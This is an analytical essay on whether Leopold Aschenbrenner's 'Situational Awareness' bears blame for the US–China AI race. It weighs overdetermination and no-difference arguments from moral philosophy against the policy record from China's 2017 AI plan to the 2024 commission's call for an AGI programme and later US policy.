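# Overdetermination and the blame for a single essay on the US–China AI race

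## The argument that one more AI race essay adds no blame

In the AI race, the United States and China compete to develop the most capable artificial intelligence first, and each side's effort spurs the other's. People disagree about how far the race has gone and whether it is bad at all. Many essays, reports and speeches use race rhetoric, which presents AI as a contest the United States must win against China.

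Critics hold that race rhetoric helps to produce the race. American officials read that China is rushing to develop AI and fund a similar effort, which gives Chinese officials a reason to do what the Americans feared. Authors can reply that Washington was already full of such talk, so one more essay changed nothing, and nobody is to blame for changing nothing. Moral philosophers know this argument well, because people who join in a harm that many others are already doing tend to make it. They say that they took only one more flight, or cast only one more vote for a bad law. Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on what happened in Washington and Beijing and partly on what blame requires.

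Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is a good test of the answer. He argued publicly and at length for winning the race, and within months people were asking whether he had helped to start it.

### What Aschenbrenner argued

Aschenbrenner released the essay on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had fired him that April. He says it was for seeking outside experts' comments on a safety document. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched the 165-page text alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

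He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". BMann Consulting's *Article* reprints the chapter summaries containing that phrase beneath the remark that the whole thing is "a form of American propaganda". He based his forecast on growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each roughly threefold a year, plus the gains from turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks. Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then do AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This would lead to superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human.

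*Situational Awareness* takes up China in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner begins with the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed the fourth-largest army in the world in a hundred-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated scientists would fit a century of military invention into less than a decade. He expects the leading side to be able to destroy even a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire.

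He also thinks China could build superintelligence. Its models trailed the best American ones in mid-2024, but its factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. In a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms. With superintelligence, the Communist Party could use obedient robot police and surveillance of every citizen to make its rule permanent. He therefore concludes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win."

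Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead big enough to let it slow down for safety. He regards a tight race as the most dangerous situation. With a lead of two months, he argues, the United States would have no margin and would rush ahead whatever the risk. With a lead of two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical point to make sure it could control its systems. He considers an international treaty on safety "fanciful", since any signatory could gain a huge edge by secretly starting a crash programme, and he would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. The obvious worry is that people in Beijing can read the chapter too, and that it could spur China to race harder. Richard Hanania raises this worry in the title of *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*.

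Hanania also thought that some of the proposals on laboratory security, which take up a good deal of the essay, were easy improvements. Aschenbrenner complained in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that American AI companies protect their secrets about as well as a random start-up does. He expected them to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He wanted data centres with no outside connection, vetted staff and government help, and he called the matter "maybe even the single most important thing we need to do today". Another chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*, is about control. Developers steer current systems largely by having people rate their answers and rewarding the good ones, which stops working once people can no longer tell good answers from bad. Aschenbrenner called this "an unsolved technical problem", but he believed it was solvable and wanted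 much more ambitious efforts.

A reader who acted only on those two chapters would have guarded the laboratories and funded alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend). If that is a good thing, any verdict on the whole essay has to count it in the essay's favour. But the two chapters are hard to separate from the rest. He argues for security partly because theft would lead to a neck-and-neck race. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he combines the pieces under the name "AGI Realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that "America must lead", and that "We need to not screw it up".

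Aschenbrenner himself made a version of the excuse that others later made for him. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts that the American government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He expects leaps in what the models can do, enormous revenues, and a frightening demonstration or two to alert American officials, and he expects the same leaps to alert Beijing. If he is right, his essay was hardly needed to alert either government.

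Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb fits this argument poorly. He quotes the physicist James Chadwick, who realized in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable and that some country would build one. Yet he also credits Chadwick's report for the British government with having "finally spurred the Manhattan Project into action", after American officials had let the matter drift. He notes that the physicist Leo Szilard believed the authorities' sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year. So a document can speed up something that was coming anyway, and a year is a long time in a race. Aschenbrenner also closes by telling his readers that the fate of the world rests on a few hundred people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing they read or do will change the outcome.

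### The exchange of November 2024

Five months later, the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI.

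The next morning a commenter called sapphire wrote of having cried all day, and added, "And we contributed to this." Sapphire said that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's report and that he had promoted it hard, but that "the background work predates Leopold's involvement." Sapphire meant this last remark as a confession on behalf of more people, and followed it with "We were totally careless and self aggrandizing." From someone else, the same remark would be an excuse for Aschenbrenner. Earlier work by others can reduce one person's share of the blame or make more people blameworthy, and the fact that it came first is not enough to determine which.

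In the same thread, MichaelDickens did not feel like a contributor, but perhaps like someone who could have done more to prevent the outcome. akash thought it likely that the essay had influenced the commission, but asked whether "we" had made Aschenbrenner write the China chapter the way he did. Habryka answered that a non-trivial fraction of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community and its ideas, and doubted that he would have written the essay without the community.

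One participant in the same thread, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, accepted all of Habryka's answer but still denied that blame could attach to "the entire EA community". The participant drew a comparison with the physicists of the 1930s. Without them there would have been no nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether better ethical norms among them would have prevented the bomb. This reply contains two separate points. First, making a difference may not be enough for blame, since nuclear weapons depended on the physics community and nobody blames all of it. Second, acting better might have made no difference.

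A critic told the AI safety movement that it had spent years announcing that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful, and that it could hardly be shocked when some people took this as a cue to build it first. In an undated reply, one writer asked, "What is the counterfactual? How does anything better happen if you don't say anything". The same writer pointed out that a substantial part of the movement had advised against such public talk, so any blame could not fall evenly. This exchange was about years of public warnings by many people. Aschenbrenner's defenders can ask the same question about his essay, but the answer may well differ because the warnings were about a danger to everyone, while he used his China chapter to tell one country to win.

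One commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, argued that American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, were enough by themselves to start an arms race. If he is right, the race had a sufficient cause before Aschenbrenner published his essay. Another commenter, David Mathers, suspected that the commission mattered less than Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essay on social media, because personal loyalty matters so much to her father. Mathers's guess counts against overdetermination, since it describes a way this essay in particular might have reached someone with power.

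### The argument in premises

Nobody in the thread set the defence out in full. Stated carefully, it is short:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if her act made a difference to it.
2. The race would have run the same course without the essay.
3. So the essay's author is not to blame for the race.

This is the no-difference argument. An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different in the counterfactual, the situation in which the person did not act. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts (1) and (2) has to accept (3). Premise 1 is a moral claim that some philosophers defend and others reject. Premise 2 is a historical claim that is hard to check, because nobody can observe how 2024 would have gone without the essay.

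The usual argument for premise 2 is that the race was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. If two cooks, without noticing each other, each tip a cup of salt into the same soup, and either cup alone would have made it inedible, then each cup is a redundant contribution, meaning that the outcome would still have occurred without it. Other causes are easy to find in Aschenbrenner's case. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces talk of a race back to China's national AI plan of 2017 and to Mark Zuckerberg's warnings to the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018.

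Premise 2 could also be true because nobody with power acted on the essay, in which case it contributed nothing, not even redundantly. Defenders seldom say which reason they mean, and they should, because an author has a much simpler case if the essay influenced no one than if it pushed in the same direction as a hundred others.

Each cook's cup of salt made the soup saltier, even though neither cook made a difference to whether it was edible. A similar distinction applies to premise 2. "There would have been a race anyway" is a weaker claim than "the race would have run the same course". Bipartisan alarm about China before June 2024 is good evidence for the weaker claim, but the argument depends on the stronger one, which covers how fast the race goes, how much governments spend on it and how much room they leave for agreement. Without the stronger claim, the author escapes blame for the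 existence of the race but could still be blamed for making it worse.

Premise 1 also creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's admirers, who may hold that he did the country a service by alerting it. If blame for an outcome requires making a difference to it, credit presumably does too. His admirers then cannot both excuse the essay because it changed nothing and credit it with alerting the country.

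People often draw a stronger conclusion than (3): that the essay adds no culpability at all, so that its author is exactly as blameless as if he had never written it. Premises 1 and 2 do not yield this. They concern blame for the race, and a person can be to blame for other things, including the way she acted. Let one of the cooks pour the salt out of spite, believing hers to be the only cup. By premise 1 she is not to blame for the ruined dinner. She is surely to blame for trying to ruin it. To reach the stronger conclusion, the defender has to add a premise:

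4. An author is to blame for publishing an essay only if she is to blame for the race it encouraged.

Premise 4 is much harder to believe than premise 1. It would clear an author of blame for knowingly lying about Chinese capabilities, as long as the lie changed nothing. Sapphire's word "careless" is a charge about conduct, and premise 4 would also rule out that charge, regardless of how anyone had behaved.

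### Cause, reason and blame

Much of the argument's appeal comes from giving one answer to three questions: whether the essay caused anything, whether there was a reason not to write it, and whether its author is blameworthy. The forum thread also mixes these questions. "Contributed" is about causes, "careless" is about fault, and the question of how anything better happens if nobody speaks is about what people had reason to do.

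When two cooks each add enough salt to ruin a soup, whether one of them ruined it, whether she had a reason not to pour, and whether she is to blame are separate questions. If we test for causation by asking whether the soup would have been fine without one cook's cup, then neither cook's salt ruined it. Nothing else ruined it, so the test is probably wrong, at least as a complete account of causing. It is clearer that a cook who doesn't know what the other has done has a good reason not to pour, because as far as she can tell, her cup may be the one that spoils dinner. She had that reason even if the soup turns out to have been ruined anyway. Blame depends on further facts about her. If someone had relabelled the salt as sugar, that would not change what she caused or remove the reason not to pour, but nobody should blame her.

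Whether the essay had an effect depends on what officials read and did after June 2024. But Aschenbrenner had to decide whether to publish before then, when he could not know whether his essay would be one among hundreds or the one that a president's daughter shared. Whether he had good reason to publish also depends on whether the race is bad and whether he was right that an American lead is the only safe path. If he was right, he had a strong reason to publish, and proof that the essay changed American policy would be to his credit. If he was wrong, he may have had a strong reason to leave out the China chapter, even if it changed nothing.

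Whether he is blameworthy depends on what he believed and how carefully he came to believe it, and his essay contains evidence for and against him. He wrote that the greatest danger lay in a neck-and-neck race, so he cannot claim he was unaware of the risk. He also explained why he thought a long American lead was the way to avoid that danger, and someone who publishes a sincere and careful argument that turns out to be mistaken is less blameworthy than someone who never considered what publishing it might lead to.

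## Race talk and policy before and after June 2024

Defenders of the essay can point to seven years of race rhetoric before it, and to regulations that American officials justified in the same terms. This history supports some parts of premise 2 better than others. By June 2024 Washington had long treated China as a rival in AI. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did not call for a state programme to build AGI until five months after the essay appeared, and the Trump administration's AI policy came later still.

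### From a Go match to the chip controls

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat China's best player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators call the defeat a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) links the two events. But two months is a short time to draft a national plan, so the match may only have helped the plan win support.

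The State Council set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time) by 2030. The State Council also promised laws and ethical norms for AI.

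American technology and defence companies noticed at once. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that ranked the contest at least as high as the space race. Yi-Ling Lu describes this in Transformer and also recounts a New Yorker report about Sam Altman of OpenAI. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Officials had therefore heard both the claim about China and the comparison with the atomic bomb seven years before Aschenbrenner published his essay.

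In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the rivalry official standing. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," its members warned in their final report. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. They got a good part of what they asked for. By Lu's figures, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

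The White House was also thinking about a race to AGI well before the essay. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, brought together officials from several agencies to work through how an AI arms race with China might unfold and how the government would respond. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, their scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. This exercise is stronger evidence for premise 2 than speeches are, because the officials involved could act on their conclusions.

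On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Lu, drawing on reporting in WIRED, traces the controls to a handful of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and then worked for Schmidt's commission. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the essay came out in June 2024, twenty months after the controls.

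Both parties supported this turn against China. In July 2022 the Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States, by 64 votes to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and 146 Democrats joined the Republican majority. Neither vote was about AGI, and the second was only partly about technology. But they show that before Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, a politician in either party could be tough on Chinese technology without much risk.

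American and Chinese officials also held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, three weeks before the essay came out, according to the notes to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's chapter.

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay did not cause the general belief in a US–China AI rivalry or the 2022 export controls, because both came before it.

Aschenbrenner's argument that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest was not new either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites him for this idea alongside several earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. According to Lu, the idea caught on in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, together with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly.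 Lu counts Aschenbrenner's essay among the texts that spread this thinking. Another was an essay from the same year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly while denying its rivals chips.

### The companies that spread the story

Some of the others who described AI as a race between the US and China had far more money than Aschenbrenner. In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how technology companies used the race with China to get what they wanted from Washington. Lu's article in Transformer draws largely on that study.

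The companies wanted different things. Mark Zuckerberg invoked Chinese competitors in 2018 to argue against restricting facial recognition. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the military, invoked them to argue for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2024 California legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and tied all its proposals to beating China, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

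Companies on opposite sides of the dispute over chip controls both appealed to the idea of a US–China AI race. Anthropic wanted tighter controls so that China would not reach powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Since both sides used the idea, people would probably still have believed in it without any one essayist.

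The study gives strong evidence for premise 2 on how many people were telling the race story, but weaker evidence on what they achieved by telling it. Lu describes lobbying, donations and appointments, such as that of Michael Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive who became one of Trump's top AI officials. Policies that suited the companies followed. But companies often lobby for things they don't get, and some of these officials may already have believed in the race. The fact that a policy followed the essay isn't enough to show that the essay caused it, and the fact that it followed lobbying isn't enough to show that the companies would have brought it about without the essay.

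### What China was aiming at

The no-difference argument often rests on the State Council's 2017 plan, which set targets for an AI industry and for a leading position in research. A country can lead the world in translation software, factory robots and face recognition without trying to build a machine that is smarter than any human.

Jacob Helberg was one of the twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which asked for an AGI programme. On the day the commission published its report, he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's findings were more cautious. In the report's technology chapter, it credited China with rapid advances in AI but judged that China was having "mixed success" and that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models. None of the key findings on AI mentions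 a Chinese project to build AGI.

Later Chinese policy looks much the same. Lu points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, support the economy and soften the effects of an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that everyone ends up using. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which Lu thinks a serious state project would have to do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also focuses on industrial use. It warns that Chinese manufacturers could build a lasting advantage from factory data and freely available models, even if export controls keep the best training chips out of China.

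On the other side, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, say they want to build AGI, and the government's five-year plan of March 2026 promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Lu reads that wording as noncommittal and notes that the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose" AI, so even a direct mention is hard to interpret. Funding has also been modest. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

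A government with a secret programme would not announce it, however, and a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders decided after they saw ChatGPT. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI recommendation to his colleagues, made a similar argument. He told Axios (2025) that he had urged them to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. This may be a good reason to prepare, but it is not evidence that China was racing towards AGI in June 2024. A defender who claims that Beijing had already started the race needs such evidence.

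On balance, the public record supports Lu. Writing in autumn 2026, Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

If they are right, the 2017 plan is still excellent evidence that the rivalry is older than the essay, since it alarmed Americans whether or not they understood it. But it is weak evidence that a race to AGI was coming anyway, because a race needs at least two participants and China was pursuing a different goal. On this reading, American race rhetoric in 2024 could still have influenced whether Beijing joined.

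The same reading also helps Aschenbrenner. If China had still not joined more than two years after he published, then the race his critics fear most, between two governments to build superintelligence, has not happened, and nobody can be to blame for it yet. His critics would have to limit their complaint to the haste, spending and loosened rules of a United States that believes it is in a race.

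### How an essay could speed up a race

An essay can affect the US–China AI race by influencing American policy. An American official reads it, or hears about it from someone who has, and becomes convinced that AGI is close and that the first country to get it will dominate the rest. She then has to persuade others in the government, because her belief alone doesn't change policy. If she succeeds, the government spends more, restricts more exports or drops a safety rule, and American developers move faster. Chinese officials see this and respond. Any of these steps can fail. Experiments on opinion writing make it plausible that an essay could convince an official, but many convinced officials have failed to persuade the rest of the government.

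The essay could also have an effect through Beijing, even if every American official ignored it. If Chinese officials took Aschenbrenner to be describing what powerful Americans intended, his forecast of a lead large enough to disarm a nuclear rival would give them a reason to start a crash programme of their own. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which what one country does to feel safe makes another feel threatened, so both arm and neither ends up safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere prospect of one country reaching superintelligence first could set off an intense security dilemma. They add that fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack even if the fears were groundless. An essay that spread such fears could therefore do harm whether or not its forecast was right.

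Beijing was already reacting to American policy before June 2024. In March 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up China's drive for technological self-reliance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded that export controls and China's own AI ambitions had sped up the development of the Chinese chip industry. In late May 2024, about a week before the essay appeared, China's main state chip fund announced it had raised another $47.5 billion. By one estimate, the state had already put more than $150 billion into chips over the previous decade.

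All of these were responses to what the American government did. Governments usually care more about each other's regulations than about essays by private citizens, because regulations take effect. The essay's influence on Beijing probably matters most if it passed through Washington. A private citizen's call for an American victory is easier to dismiss than a congressional commission's call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. If the essay helped to produce the commission's call, it could have alarmed Beijing that way.

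Alarm can also push governments to negotiate, as it did at times in the Cold War. Someone who shows that the essay frightened Chinese officials still has to show that they responded by racing.

### Evidence that the essay moved anyone

The November 2024 recommendation is the best place to look for the essay's influence. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defence to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

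The best evidence of the essay's influence is an official's statement that reading it changed her mind, although people misremember why they came to believe things, and some name a famous text to look well read. A citation shows that somebody on the staff knew of the text, but staff often add citations to support a conclusion they have already reached. Similar wording is weaker evidence, since two writers may have borrowed from a third. If the only evidence is that a recommendation came after the essay, it hardly counts, because many unrelated things did too.

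The endnotes to the AI section of the commission's technology chapter do not cite Aschenbrenner. The chapter does quote Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who admired the essay, but only on quantum computing. The commission cited no sources for its recommendation, so the missing citation is only weak evidence against the essay's influence.

Kuiken's interview with Axios is the closest thing to an insider's account. He says he proposed the AGI programme himself, citing the risk of surprise, the value of moving first, and a preference for American democracy rather than the Chinese government controlling such a technology. He does not mention Aschenbrenner in the edited interview. His reasons are equally consistent with having read the essay and with having spent the year among people who talked in similar terms.

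Other witnesses think the essay mattered, but none of them was making the decision. Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that his first reaction was "Oh man, another one", but that after reading it he had the sense that "some general or national security person" would take it as a call to action. That was a prediction, and he named no general who had done so. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the United States might secure a superintelligence project against Chinese spies. It reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published.

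That last judgement is the most useful one in the record because it is specific about his contribution. On this view, he did not invent the idea of a state project but spread it from a small circle to a large one. If that is right, premise 2 is somewhat doubtful as applied to the recommendation. An idea that circulates among engineers in San Francisco may never reach a commissioner in Washington, so someone who brings it there can matter even if the idea is old.

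Aschenbrenner wrote at length about the Manhattan Project, and the commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program". This resemblance is weaker evidence of the essay's influence than it looks, because Altman had used the phrase with intelligence officials in 2017, and Americans commonly invoke the Manhattan Project when they want the government to build something big and fast. The legal tools are a closer match. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks whether the government used the Defense Production Act for the project the essay proposed, and DX ratings rest on the same law. But anyone in Washington planning a crash programme would think of that law.

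The differences are at least as striking. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly for the sake of safety, and he put laboratory security near the top of his list. The two specific actions under the commission's recommendation concern contracts and supplies, not the security of the laboratories or the control of the systems they build. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he granted that there were "definitely risks along the way" but repeated that he preferred America to have it. If the commissioners took their idea from the essay, they adopted its call for a race but left out most of its concern for safety.

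The commission held its hearing on emerging technologies on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay came out, and its report was current to 11 October, four months after. The essay therefore appeared early enough to affect the report. In September, Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers on X, which exposed it to many people who would never otherwise have opened a book-length document about AI. The commissioners also heard from 59 witnesses over the year and received classified briefings, and any of the witnesses or briefers could have given them the same idea.

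Someone on the commission or its staff had very likely come across the essay by October, and they had very likely met the idea of a state AGI project elsewhere too. The essay most likely made the proposal easier to put forward and for others to accept. It may also have brought the proposal into that year's report rather than a later one. Nothing in the record proves either effect, but the evidence also doesn't support a defender who says that the commission would certainly have written the same sentence in the same year without Aschenbrenner.

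We can only guess whether Ivanka Trump ever discussed the essay with her father and whether he cared, but his administration's later decisions provide a partial check on those guesses.

### The pace and terms of later policy

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in late July 2025 with the words "Winning the Race" on the cover (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). In the plan, officials proposed to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage states from regulating AI and get government agencies, above all the Pentagon, to buy AI faster.

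But it was a different race from Aschenbrenner's. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On that view it makes sense to sell American chips widely, and the administration decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which annoyed many national security experts. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, flatly contradicted the essay by calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". But the administration may have been divided, since Axios reported that Trump, like Biden, saw beating China to superhuman AI as an existential battle.

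Dubach compared the essay's forecasts and proposals with events up to May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true or were on track, but most of the political proposals had made no progress or lost ground. The laboratories had not merged into a national project, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars for one, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and export controls had loosened. Some of the essay's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so these results could still change.

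This record counts against the view that Aschenbrenner steered American policy, because if he had, the chips would not have gone to China. It counts less against the view that he helped spread the sense of being in a race. A writer can persuade people that they are in a race and still have no say in the policies that follow. Officials who wanted fewer regulations could use the race as a reason to drop them without caring when AGI would arrive.

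Events after June 2024 that he had no part in also strongly affected the pace of the race. On the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks argued that the model showed how close the race was, and that Trump had therefore been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" while the new administration was considering tighter export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the intensification of the rivalry from the rapid development of generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, which had begun well before the essay. Model releases probably affected the pace more than any essay did, but the essay could still have had a small effect, which would be enough to make premise 2 false.

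Rhetoric may matter more for the terms on which the two countries compete, because diplomacy depends on what officials can be seen to do. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed to its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington in 2026, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. At about the same time, two years after the Geneva meeting, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were still considering whether to hold regular official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

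The Chinese participant was complaining about a government document, and Sanders's critics could form their opinions of Chinese officials without Aschenbrenner. Still, calling a safety treaty "fanciful", as the essay does, contributes slightly to a climate in which talks stall. How much difference the essay could have made depends on which outcome a critic blames it for.

| Outcome | In place before June 2024 | What the essay could still have changed |
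|---|---|---|
| General belief in a US–China rivalry over AI | China's 2017 plan and the American reaction to it; the 2021 commission report; large votes from both parties in Congress; years of company lobbying | Very little |
| The 2022 export controls | The controls themselves, from October 2022 | Nothing about their adoption; at most, later decisions to tighten or loosen them |
| The call for a state AGI programme | Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project" claim of 2017; years of talk in Silicon Valley; the White House exercise of 2022 | How widely the idea spread, when the commission took it up, and possibly whether it did |
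| The pace and terms of later policy | Rising Pentagon budgets for AI; chip controls; a new $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund; a first round of talks in Geneva | Some of the haste and some of the hostility to talks, though by May 2026 most of the essay's political proposals had failed |

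## Which kinds of redundancy could excuse an author

People who say that the race would have happened without Aschenbrenner's essay may mean that many others were making the same case, that officials had already made up their minds, that another text reached those officials first, or that somebody else would have written much the same essay. Some of these claims excuse an author far better than others, and one works even if premise 1 is false.

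### Tom's load

In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, the philosophers Barry and Øverland imagine Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel waste from their gardens into the water, and the lake rises over the island and drowns him. One of them, Tom, is getting rid of soil he dug up while looking for valuables, and his load alone would have harmed nobody.

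Tom always knows which version of the story he is in. In one, Robinson would have lived if Tom had kept his load out of the lake. In another, the other fifty loads are enough to drown Robinson whatever Tom does. In the last, Tom arrives with his shovel after Robinson is dead.

If Tom's load is needed to kill Robinson, Tom has an obvious and weighty reason not to shovel. If Robinson is already dead, it is hard to see what reason Tom could have, unless shovelling would be disrespectful. Barry and Øverland think any compensation for Robinson's relatives would then have to come from the people who shovelled earlier. Premise 1 matters in the hard case, where Tom's load is one of more than enough to kill Robinson.

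A defender of the essay who points to the chip controls of October 2022 compares Aschenbrenner to a man who arrives after the drowning, while one who points to years of speeches and lobbying places him among the fifty-one. Arriving too late is much the better excuse, because nobody on any side of the argument thinks a person can be blamed for something that had already happened. But it applies only to decisions made before the essay appeared. Robinson's drowning is a single event, whereas governments make new decisions about AI every few months, so an essay that came too late for one decision may have come in time to affect the next.

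### Two stones and one window

Bill and Ben each throw a stone at a shop window. Bill's stone smashes the glass, and Ben's flies through the hole a moment later. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause brings about the outcome before a second, sufficient cause can act. If either had stayed at home, the other would have broken the window. Bill plainly broke it, even though neither of them made a difference to whether it broke.

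An author in Bill's position can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway, but not that he didn't do it. This is easier to see when the harm is worse. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in which one person gives the victim a fatal poison and another shoots him dead a few minutes before the poison would have killed him. Petersson says that the shooter alone caused his death, though she may be tempted to think she isn't responsible because he would have died that evening anyway.

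Suppose that the essay persuaded a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2024, and that a think tank's paper with the same argument reached her in July. Aschenbrenner would then be in Bill's position, even though she would have been persuaded by August without him. If the paper had reached her first and already persuaded her by the time she read the essay, he would be in Ben's. To tell which position he was in, a historian would need to know what she read and when, because proof that she would have been persuaded by the autumn either way is consistent with both.

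Nobody has published that about Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI programme. He did tell Axios that "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which sounds as if he had picked up the idea from many people. He also had his own reason for comparing the programme to the Manhattan Project, which he said had worked through contracts with industry, as the Apollo programme had. If his remarks are a fair guide, no single text caused his proposal, and his case is closer to the lake than to the broken glass.

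### "Already said" and "would have said"

In the lake and shop-window cases, the other people have acted. An author may instead argue that he was replaceable because someone else would have written such an essay, even though nobody had yet. Garvey gives an everyday version of this excuse in an essay on climate change, which is that if you didn't drive an SUV, maybe someone else would.

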